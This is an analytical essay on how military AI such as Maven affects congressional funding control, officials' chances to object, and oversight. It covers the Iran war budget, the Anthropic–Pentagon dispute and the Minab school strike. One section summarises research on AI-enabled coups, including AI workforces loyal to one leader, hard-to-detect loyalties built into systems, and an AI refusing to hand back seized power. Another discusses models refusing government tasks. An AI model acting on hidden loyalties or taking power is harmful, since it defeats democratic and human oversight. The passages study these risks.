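A planning system could also commit stocks and contracts before Congress votes. Maven already matches weapons to targets, and the Iran war has drawn heavily on American munitions. Such software might go on to order replacements, though this is an inference. In a hypothetical case, an account holds $1.2 billion for a year of spare parts, or $100 million a month. A system forecasts a crisis, and officials approve $1 billion of its suggested orders in the first six months. Each order is lawful when they sign it, because the account still has money. But only $200 million remains for the rest of the year, so Congress must add more or accept that some aircraft will not fly.

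An impatient general could empty the account in the same way without software. Automation would make the problem harder to notice if many officials each approved a few small orders and nobody watched the total. It could also help prevent the problem, since a budget office could use the same data to see months ahead that an account was running out. The Antideficiency Act applies to officers and employees, not to software. If a system placed orders by itself, the official who had approved its rules would presumably be responsible, but none of the cases described here settles that question.

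Long contracts can limit Congress's later choices even when AI has no part in writing them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* warns that without enough yearly funding, multiyear contracts tie up a growing share of the budget and leave less for unforeseen needs. An AI planner that recommended more such contracts would add to this pressure.

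Software could also replace people whose pay would have required new money. Soldiers and civilian staff create new obligations every pay period, so if the force grows, the department soon has to go back to Congress. In 2026, for example, the administration asked Congress to approve moving $4.3 billion between accounts, mostly for Army personnel and operations. CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* attributes the request to growth in the number of soldiers rather than to the war.

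The rest is inference. If 20 people with Maven can do the work of a targeting cell of 2,000, as the Army exercises suggested, a president could expand a campaign without asking Congress for money to pay more staff. Congress has to fund the machines too, but while it pays for extra troops when a war needs them, it buys drones and data centres years earlier, without knowing how a president will use them. During a lapse in funding, a system with multi-year funding could also keep running after the civilian analysts who check its output had been furloughed.

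### Paying for the Iran war afterwards

The administration began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 without asking Congress for money. An initial figure of $200 billion met stiff opposition in March. On 15 April the White House budget director, Russell Vought, told legislators he could not estimate the war's cost, according to Arab News' *White House offers no hint of Iran war cost* (2026). In May, Hegseth put the cost at $29 billion. By late June the Pentagon was telling senators it needed about $80 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon seeks $80 billion from Congress for Iran war* (2026).

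Vought sent the formal request on 24 June, 116 days after the first strikes and a day after the Senate voted to halt the war. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Letter to the Honorable Mike Johnson* (2026), he asked for $87.6 billion in supplemental funding, which is money added after Congress has settled the year's budget. Of this, $67.1 billion was for the Department of Defense. The rest included help for farmers, a response to Ebola and $1 billion for a railway station in New York.

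Much of the defence money had little to do with Iran either. Vought told Congress that the war had cost about $30 billion. CSIS used that total and earlier wartime requests to estimate how much of each item went to the war. It acknowledges some guesswork, because the department gave less detail on its ten items than other departments did on theirs. CSIS derived its estimates for operations, readiness and fuel from the $30 billion total.

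| Item | Requested, $ billion | Estimated war cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | 21.0 | 7.6 |
| Operations | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Other classified programmes | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| Cybersecurity and autonomy | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| Tracking of moving aircraft and a space data network | 4.0 | 0 |
| Drones | 2.4 | 0 |
| Readiness | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Fuel | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Administration priorities" | 1.2 | 0 |
| National Guard | 0.8 | 0.4 |

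CSIS concludes that the drone money and most of the autonomy money would develop forces for future conflicts. The drone money was not described as replacing the 25 large MQ-9 drones lost in the war. An urgent request for a war can thus include funding for AI-related programmes that would normally compete for money in the yearly budget. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) says the letter had too little detail to show whether the administration had asked for the same things twice. The administration's 2027 budget already sought $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the department's office for autonomous weapons.

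Congress has not approved the money. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, said she would not "rubber-stamp tens of billions more for this disastrous war of choice", according to The Korea Times' *Trump asks Congress for more funds to fight Iran* (2026). In July the House narrowly passed a budget resolution that would let its Armed Services Committee propose $60 billion for war-related needs. As of mid-November the Senate had not acted on either that plan or the supplemental, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

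The refusal did not stop the war, because Congress had provided about $1 trillion for defence the year before. These sources contain no accusation that the department spent beyond its appropriations, which would break the Antideficiency Act. Congress still faces similar pressure to provide more money, because depleted munitions stocks leave the country less prepared for any other war, so a senator who opposes the Iran campaign may still vote to refill them.

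Depleted munitions stocks also give opponents of the war bargaining power. In December, Senate Democrats were discussing support for part of the money in return for an end to operations against Iran, although Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) describes the talks as early. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, was exploring a way to fund munitions without funding more offensive operations. Congress may therefore have more influence in the war's tenth month than it had in the first.

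### Funding AI through reconciliation

The administration wanted about $1.45 trillion for defence in 2027. It asked for $1.1 trillion through the yearly appropriations bills and $350 billion through reconciliation. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, reports that the reconciliation request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production. Together these two items make up more than a quarter of the reconciliation request.

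A reconciliation bill must still pass both chambers of Congress, and it becomes law in the same way as any other bill. The Senate can pass it by a simple majority, whereas opponents can normally block a bill that has fewer than 60 votes. A party that controls both chambers can therefore approve the spending without the other party's support.

Funding defence through reconciliation also changes which legislators examine the request. The appropriations committees review defence accounts every year and can cut a programme that performs badly. In the 2025 reconciliation law, which provided roughly $150 billion for defence, the Armed Services committees wrote the defence provisions instead. They know the subject well, but Congress approves such money once rather than every year.

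The department argues that reconciliation gives it the flexibility to make large, one-time investments. That argument is reasonable for building a data centre but weaker for running one, since electricity, staff and replacement chips cost money every year. If a future Congress had doubts about the data centre's AI systems, it would be deciding whether to keep paying for something the military already relied on. This too is an inference, because Congress has not yet funded the $46 billion request.

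Appropriators in both chambers objected, including Republicans. In their report on the 2027 bill, the House appropriators called the split request "risky and uncoordinated". Steptoe (2026), a law firm that follows the budget, notes that Collins also preferred a supplemental to reconciliation. These committees have their own influence to protect, but their complaints are specific:

- The administration asked for more than $43 billion in one-time money to begin munitions contracts that would last several years. The Senate committee called this "at best, a contradiction in terms".
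- When Congress extends the yearly bills for a few months, it does not extend programmes paid for through reconciliation.
- Almost a year after the 2025 law passed, agencies had committed only half of its money.

The slow spending weakens the claim that the money was too urgent for the normal process. It also leaves the executive in control of approved but uncommitted money, which it can use for the law's stated purposes without another vote in Congress.

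In November 2026 the Senate committee prepared a defence bill that would move nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request back into yearly appropriations. It includes $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system, and $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, far less than the $53.6 billion the administration wanted for drones through reconciliation. MeriTalk does not list the AI infrastructure among the programmes moved. The bill would give Congress yearly control over part of the programme and leave much of the rest unfunded unless another bill paid for it.

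### The position in December 2026

By early December, neither the reconciliation request nor the supplemental had become law. Senate Republicans passed an internal resolution on 10 November urging a reconciliation bill before the new Congress meets. Later that month they left private meetings more open to a defence deal with Democrats, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Jewish Insider now considers it unlikely that Congress will advance the $350 billion bill this year. Republicans lose control of both chambers on 3 January and will then be unable to pass such a bill on their own.

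The more immediate task was to keep the government open after 11 December. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected a temporary measure lasting until "sometime in February or March". The White House wanted to add $5 billion for Golden Dome and more than $21 billion for two submarine programmes, which would put some of its military plans into a bill that Congress must pass quickly to avoid a shutdown.

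Disputes over the war and total spending also put the NDAA in doubt. Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle it together with the defence appropriations, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Even if the NDAA passes, it can authorise AI programmes but cannot fund them. A temporary funding measure would generally hold spending at existing levels, so the $46 billion for AI infrastructure would need a separate decision. The department can still use money from earlier laws, including any remaining 2025 reconciliation funds.

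## Acting with fewer officials who can object

A president who has a legal argument and the money for a plan still needs people to carry it out. The analysts, planners, lawyers and officers involved can ask awkward questions, work slowly, refuse, or report it to an inspector general (a department's internal watchdog) or a congressional committee. This check exists mainly because large operations need many people, so it may weaken as software does more of the work.

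Refusing is riskier for some of these people than for others. Courts-martial presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, so a soldier who disobeys an order they believe is unlawful may go to prison if the court disagrees. A civilian official usually risks only their career. In March 2004 the leaders of the US Justice Department declined to certify a secret surveillance programme as lawful and prepared to resign together. President George W. Bush first renewed the programme without their certification, then agreed to change it.

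Leaders can also remove officials who object, which requires no software. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. But a dismissal makes news, and the successor may be just as willing to object. When a planning system makes a lawyer's review unnecessary, nobody loses a job, so there is no dismissal for the press to report.

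### How the occasions disappear

Suppose a president asks for a plan to seize a foreign oil terminal, which he says is supplying attacks on American ships. AI could change the staff work as follows:

1. An analyst normally writes the assessment and has to say how confident she is in it. If a system drafts it, she edits a finished text. She can still object, but nobody has asked for her opinion.
2. Specialists in transport, fuel and medical care normally hear of the plan because someone needs an answer from them. Software that already holds their data can produce the answer, and they first learn of the operation when the orders arrive.
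3. A lawyer normally reads the whole plan. If the lawyers have turned their rules into an automatic check, only plans that fail it reach a lawyer. This one passes, because the check looks for hospitals near the target and does not ask whether Congress has authorised the attack.
4. Commanders normally brief hundreds of crew members before the first wave. If drones fly it, they brief a few dozen.

No law has changed, and the order may have every signature it needs. Each step is also reasonable because it saves time and frees specialists for other work. The example is an inference from what planning software is meant to do. None of the sources cited here describes a real operation in which officials lost their chance to object in this way.

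A serious objection becomes less likely when fewer officials know of a plan. Suppose 40 officials would once have known of it before the order went out, and each had a 5% chance of objecting. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. With six officials, it is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. These figures are invented, and real colleagues influence one another. AI could also offset the smaller number of reviewers. If software that showed its sources raised each reviewer's chance of spotting and reporting a problem to 30%, six reviewers would be about as likely as the original 40 to produce at least one objection.

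### South Korea's night of martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. AI played no reported part. A military decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, and soldiers and police went to the Assembly building. Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. By about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members had got inside, some of them over the fence, and they voted unanimously to end it. Yoon agreed to lift martial law about three and a half hours later.

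Several of his ministers opposed the plan when he gathered them shortly before the broadcast, but the constitution required him only to consult them, and he went ahead.

The people whose cooperation Yoon needed did more to obstruct him. According to later testimony, an operations chief at the command that controls the airspace over central Seoul delayed the special forces' helicopters by more than half an hour because their unit would not say what the flight was for. A colonel testified that he had received an order to pull legislators out of the National Assembly building, and that he told the troops following him not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. The deputy head of the intelligence service said he did not act on instructions to help round up politicians. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the Assembly's quick vote to lift martial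 law to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

Flight clearance is the kind of routine approval that a military would automate early. Software that checked only the unit's identity and priority would have cleared the helicopters in seconds, while a rule requiring a stated purpose might have held them longer than a nervous officer could, at least until someone overrode it. Either way, the person who wrote the rule, perhaps years earlier, would have made the decision.

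Reluctant officials may not always be able to stop a president. Yoon's plan was hasty and the country was watching it live, yet some commanders obeyed him, and soldiers broke windows to get into the building. The same officers might have failed to stop a better-prepared president. South Korean legislators could also end the emergency by a simple majority, with no veto to overcome, which Congress cannot do.

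### Three arguments about a government without resistance

Legal scholars and AI researchers have described three ways in which a government might lose its internal resistance. Deeks and Eichensehr (2024), in *Frictionless Government and Foreign Relations*, look at periods when almost everyone in government agrees. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI will strengthen the president against the rest of the constitutional system. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider how a small group might seize power outright. They need AI to do very different things:

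| Argument | What AI must be able to do | Whom AI must obey |
|---|---|---|
| Frictionless government | Nothing, as first stated. Applied to AI, it must do enough staff work for several agencies to share one analysis | Nobody in particular |
| Unitary artificial executive | Carry out or supervise much of the routine work of officials | The White House, ahead of each agency's own habits and priorities |
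| AI-enabled coup | Surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons and cyber attack, and replace people the leader depends on | One leader or a hidden master, even when the orders are illegal |

Deeks and Eichensehr define frictionless government as overwhelming agreement between the parties, between the two chambers, and between Congress and the president. It tends to appear when the country faces an external enemy. Opposition parties stop asking questions, agencies stop checking one another, and groupthink sets in. Their examples include the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and the response to the attacks of September 2001, after which Congress authorised force with one dissenting vote. In Just Security, they write that they worry about legislators enthusiastically agreeing with presidents, whereas the more familiar complaint is that Congress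 merely gives in to them.

The theory is about agreement among people, so extending it to software is an inference. Agencies that shared one supplier's model might reach the same view without any surge of patriotism. The theory fits the war with Iran poorly, though, because many legislators openly opposed the war, even if too little of the opposition was legally binding.

Rozenshtein's title refers to the theory of the unitary executive, under which the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. But a president cannot supervise all of the branch's civilian employees, who number more than two million and have their own expertise, habits and views of the law. Software that reviewed their work, or did it for them according to the White House's instructions, could give the president that control in practice. The abstract published by the Law and Technology Workshop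 (2025) lists other ways AI could increase presidential power, including broad emergency powers to manage crises that AI causes, near-perfect automated enforcement of the law, and weaker oversight of national security.

Some of this needs no great advance in AI, since checking every draft memo against a president's stated policy takes far less ability than running a war. The assumption that AI systems would be loyal to the president is more doubtful. In the Stanford wargames, different models reacted differently to the same presidential priorities. A president who cannot predict how a system will interpret an instruction does not fully control it, and may find the system harder to correct than a disobedient official.

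Davidson and colleagues assume much more capable systems. The forum version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators depend on other people, because they need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern. If AI could replace these people, a leader would no longer need to persuade them. The summary in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, that someone could build a hard-to-detect loyalty into the systems, or that a few people could keep the most powerful systems for their own use. The researchers think this could happen even in an established democracy.

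Arguments that someone could seize power by replacing soldiers with AI do not apply to software that only ranks targets and drafts plans for people to approve, because people still have to fly aircraft, load weapons, guard sites and make arrests. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that whoever replaced soldiers with AI would have to trust it to hand over the power it had seized, with few people left to restrain it if it refused. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could still go ahead.

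Still, a leader need not replace everyone. In Seoul, a few people at a few points made a difference, so automating their roles might matter more than automating half the army. This claim is weaker than the one Davidson and colleagues make, and it assumes much less capable AI. It also gives a practical reason to consider one of their remedies before more powerful systems exist. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder for one person's instructions, or one hidden flaw, to affect every system.

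### The supplier as an informal check

A company that provides AI to the military can also object by writing limits into the contract, training the model to refuse certain tasks, or declining to sell. Deeks and Eichensehr would like to see friction from outside sources, including companies, foreign governments and American states. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense has shown how much a supplier can do in practice, and what consequences it may face.

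American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this arrangement broke down.

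In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law predated what AI could do with data on Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told the company that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

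Amodei refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, while Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws meant to protect government systems from sabotage and similar threats. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from the department's systems within 180 days.

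Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March and has won one case and lost the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the designation exceeded the statute. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and conceded that the model was no riskier than any other system whose inner workings are opaque. Hegseth's threat to compel the company to supply Claude was also hard to reconcile with the idea that Claude was dangerous. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that her judgment made a temporary injunction from March permanent.

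On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In the majority's view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for the company's opinions.

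The courts also considered different ways a supplier might interfere. Lin found that the two limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used Claude. The appeals court focused on training, because Anthropic does train its models to refuse some requests. Claude had declined tasks for government users more than once. One incident that the government relied on happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic then helped fix the problem. There had also been a dispute over whether the limits applied to a military operation abroad, although Amodei maintained that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

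Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. She wrote that, under the ruling, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk designation as a threat.

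On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had emerged by early December. Unless Anthropic wins this case, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, even though Lin struck down the wider bans.

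### Should a company be able to refuse?

The government's main argument is that voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary, while nobody elected Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, welcomed the September ruling because it would stop a private firm from inserting its opinions into the chain of command. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds the practical point that a commander needs to know what a system will do, which is uncertain if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The appeals court shared the practical concern. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down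 and causing important operations to fail.

This objection would be strong if Anthropic had claimed a say over which wars to fight, but it had asked only that its product not be used in two ways, under terms the department had accepted until autumn 2025. The department was free to buy from another supplier, as Lin stressed, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The exclusion went further than a lost sale, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that the ruling exposes other American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

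Even so, suppliers are a poor substitute for officials who can refuse. A company answers to shareholders and may value the next contract more than its limits. The owner of another firm might be the president's ally and add restrictions that suit them both. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. Neither of its limits would have stopped a president from asking Claude for a plan to attack Iran. The department soon found other suppliers. Anthropic made the disagreement public, which has some value, but it did not prevent the department from doing anything.

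### Why officials may still matter

One reply to all these fears is that large organisations still need people. The US Army, for example, has grown even as the use of Maven has spread. The integrators who set up such software can object too.

But an organisation can employ many people who never get a good opportunity to refuse. A mechanic fuelling an aircraft does not know what legal advice the president received. In Seoul, the airspace officer could act because someone had to ask him for clearance and he was entitled to know why. The number of staff is therefore a poor measure of how strong this check is. A better measure would be the number of people who must act before an operation can proceed and who know enough to judge it.

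AI could give those people more help than they have now. A junior officer who receives an order at night can rarely consult a constitutional lawyer. A system could compare the order with the rules of engagement, point out that it names a protected site, and quote the passage that forbids the attack. It could do this for every order, and it has no career to put at risk. The commander who gave the order can dismiss the warning if nobody else sees it. Sending it to a lawyer outside the chain of command as well would give a second person a reason to object, though automation bias could affect the lawyer too.

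Cullen O'Keefe and three other scholars go further in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break the law even when the person in charge tells them to. An agent would be loyal to its user only within the limits of core constitutional and criminal law. This is meant to stop officials from replacing a reluctant human with what the scholars call an "AI henchman". In the South Korean case, such an agent might have refused to plan the removal of legislators from their chamber.

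### Who would define the law?

A law-following system needs someone's reading of the law, and the hard cases are those in which the readings differ. On 2 May 2026, the day after the deadline set by the War Powers Resolution, suppose an officer had asked such a system to plan another strike on Iran. It would have had to decide whether hostilities had ended on 7 April, as Trump claimed. There are four obvious candidates to settle that question in advance:

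- The developer could do it in training. A private company would then be deciding how far the president's war powers extend, which is the government's objection to Anthropic in a much stronger form.
- The executive's own lawyers could do it. An executive order of February 2025 already makes the president's and the attorney general's interpretations binding on the executive branch. A system that followed them would have planned the strike.
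- The courts could do it, but American judges have avoided deciding whether particular wars are lawful, so there is little for a system to follow.
- Congress could do it by statute. It would first have to define "hostilities", which it has not done since 1973, probably over a veto.

None of these options is satisfactory when the law is contested, and better code cannot fix that. A system could instead report that the law is disputed and send the request to a named person. A human would then make the decision, but refusal would no longer be automatic. Clear rules are easier to apply. South Korea's president must lift martial law when a majority of the National Assembly demands it, and a system can check whether a majority has done so by counting votes. A system can also check spending against a statute that bars funding for a particular operation, provided there is agreement on what the operation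 includes.

Refusals also carry a military risk. A system that mistook a lawful defence for an illegal one could refuse to act while missiles were on their way, and an enemy who knew its rules might try to trigger a refusal. Designers could reduce that risk by limiting refusals to slower decisions, such as planning a campaign or detaining civilians, and exempting missile defence.

The September ruling may make suppliers reluctant to train models to refuse unlawful orders. According to National Law Review, the decision means that training restrictions into a model can count as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. A developer that trained in such refusals without the department's agreement might therefore face the same treatment as Anthropic. This is an inference from the majority's reasoning, and no court has ruled on such a model. The department could avoid the problem by asking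 for these refusals in its contracts, but it would then be choosing to buy a system that could refuse orders from its own leaders.

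## Why legislators and courts struggle to review AI-assisted decisions

An official who wants to stop an operation has to see the plan first. A legislator or judge who reviews the operation afterwards needs a record of who decided what and on what evidence. The law professor Ashley Deeks argues that AI puts national security decisions inside a "double black box".

The executive classifies much of its national security work, so outsiders may never learn what officials decided or why. The AI model's reasoning is also hard to review. As Deeks explains in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, users and even programmers generally cannot follow the internal processes that produce a recommendation. A security clearance therefore gives reviewers access to classified information but does not let them see how the model reached its recommendation.

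Suppose an AI system warns that an Iranian convoy is preparing an attack, and the president orders a strike. A senator with clearance could read the warning and look at the satellite images behind it, but could not find out why the model gave so much weight to the convoy's fuel trucks. A human analyst could try to explain such a judgment, and although the analyst might misremember or lie, the senator could check the explanation with the analyst's colleagues.

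Deeks worries that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, and that AI will make it harder to establish whether a decision was lawful, whether it was sensible, and who was at fault if it went wrong. She does not assume that officials act in bad faith.

### What each reviewer can obtain

Congressional committees can hold closed hearings and receive classified briefings, but they depend on the executive for most of what they learn. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book on the subject, notes that legislators may not know whether AI helped to produce an intelligence report, how much autonomy a weapon had, or whether an autonomous system contributed to civilian deaths. They may therefore not know which incidents to investigate. Some may not want to know, because both parties see AI as vital to competition with China.

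During the Iran war, Congress has had trouble obtaining much simpler information. In a memo of 3 March, Hegseth barred support for congressional trips to Central Command's region without his approval. In October his department refused to let Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat who helps write spending bills, inspect an air base in Qatar that Iran had hit. It also turned away Joni Ernst, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee. The Congressional Budget Office asked for figures on lost equipment but received no answer, so it used public sources to estimate losses of at least $1.9 billion. Vedomosti's *Пентагон ограничил конгрессменам доступ к информации о войне с Ираном* (2026) reports these details, citing The Atlantic, and adds that Central Command counted about 60 meetings, calls and other contacts with Congress during the year. Some Republican senators complained that the department had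 kept Democrats out of certain classified briefings.

Murphy accuses the department of hiding the true costs of the war (Rogelberg, 2026, *Former Pentagon officials say Hegseth blocking senators from visiting Gulf bases*). The restrictions on visits may have an innocent explanation. Elizabeth Dent of the Washington Institute, a think tank, points out in UA.News' *Pentagon restricts US lawmakers’ trips to bases in Persian Gulf* that visits take up aircraft, staff and guards that a combat zone may need. But she also notes that the restrictions outlasted the main campaign. This dispute doesn't involve AI, but a department that won't let senators see a damaged base seems unlikely to give them a model's logs.

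Courts can order the government to produce evidence, but only in a case they agree to hear, and they mostly defer to the executive on national security. In the Anthropic lawsuits, American judges did examine how a military language model works, because a company that had lost a contract brought the suits. People harmed by a strike abroad cannot get into court as easily. Deeks expects the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance, which has no authority over war, to ask about an AI system's training data and error rates. Patel is not sure it would unless Congress required the disclosure.

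Executive lawyers have clearance and usually see a plan before anyone acts on it, but they have difficulty seeing how the AI reached its advice. They may be unable to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Inspectors general can also see classified material and question staff, but they work within the department they are investigating and need its cooperation.

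Allies sometimes know what Congress does not, because they share intelligence with the United States and may see which tools it is developing or using. Deeks thinks this gives them some leverage, since the United States often wants their help. NATO has bought its own version of Maven and could examine how that version behaves. But NATO still would not have the American data behind a particular strike, and allies often promise to keep what they learn secret.

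### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the department's unpublished inquiry.

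Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials for a count of at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. In March the American press reported at least 165 or at least 175. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Associated Press reconstructed the attack that summer and still found no complete list of the dead.

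The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, and only the full inquiry could explain the discrepancy.

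Planners put the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack. In days, staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets, work that would once have taken weeks or months, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, which summarises the Bloomberg investigation. About three dozen people handled the Minab target before the first missile launch. Lawyers checked that it was a legitimate military target, and specialists estimated the harm to civilians. The commander responsible confirmed, as required, that the intelligence was sufficient and the precautions adequate.

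Three dozen people could in principle have objected, far more than could have stopped many presidential decisions. But they all seem to have relied on the same database entry, so their reviews would have done little to check whether it was correct.

The officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. For reasons that remain unclear, these staff had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and they apparently took the lack of warnings as reassurance. This looks like an error of omission, the form of automation bias that the aircraft experiments could not measure. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar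 with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies.

Nothing published so far shows that software chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses. The known error was a wrong database entry, which anyone with access could have read without understanding a neural network. In the best-documented case so far, government secrecy (the outer box) has obstructed review more than the opacity of the AI (the inner box).

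### What legislators asked and what they learned

On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats, led by Sara Jacobs of California, sent Hegseth a letter with specific questions about AI. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* quotes the letter. No source cited here records a direct reply. The table compares officials' public statements with what anonymous officials told Bloomberg.

| Question in the letter | Public statements by officials | Anonymous accounts |
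|---|---|---|
| What role does AI play in choosing targets, assessing intelligence and making legal judgements? | AI tools sift large amounts of data; nothing specific on legal judgements | Maven sits between the first intelligence and the later stages of review |
| Do humans review its output, and at what point? | Humans make the final decision | About three dozen people handled the Minab target |
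| Did the military use AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target? | No answer while the inquiry continues | The site was in Maven under its old classification and became a recommended target |
| Did a person verify the target? | No answer | People approved it, but the false classification survived every stage |

When reporters asked in March whether AI had played a part in the strike, Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation, according to another report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. ProPublica reports that President Trump had already said, without evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". In May Admiral Cooper told members of Congress that he was committed to transparency. In July senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded disclosure within a week, according to ARY News' *Probe of Iran school strike release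 demanded* (2026). On 14 July Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

Yet some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. In September, the officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, but the department still described it as under way. By late November, the department had given no public reason for the strike, according to 72news.ru (2026), which also draws on The Atlantic.

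An inquiry into so many deaths takes time. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from planners to those who fired the missiles. Parts of the result may rightly stay secret, because a full account of how Central Command picks targets would help Iran hide them. But the department has been more open about its inquiry into an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. By mid-November, the Army was briefing families on its findings. It has not published the report of nearly 400 pages, but CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted copy. A major who survived the attack also sent a whistleblower complaint to the armed services committees of both chambers.

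In September, without waiting for the department, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. It said that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The United States rejects this assessment. The mission's report is not binding, but it could support a later case in an international court, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

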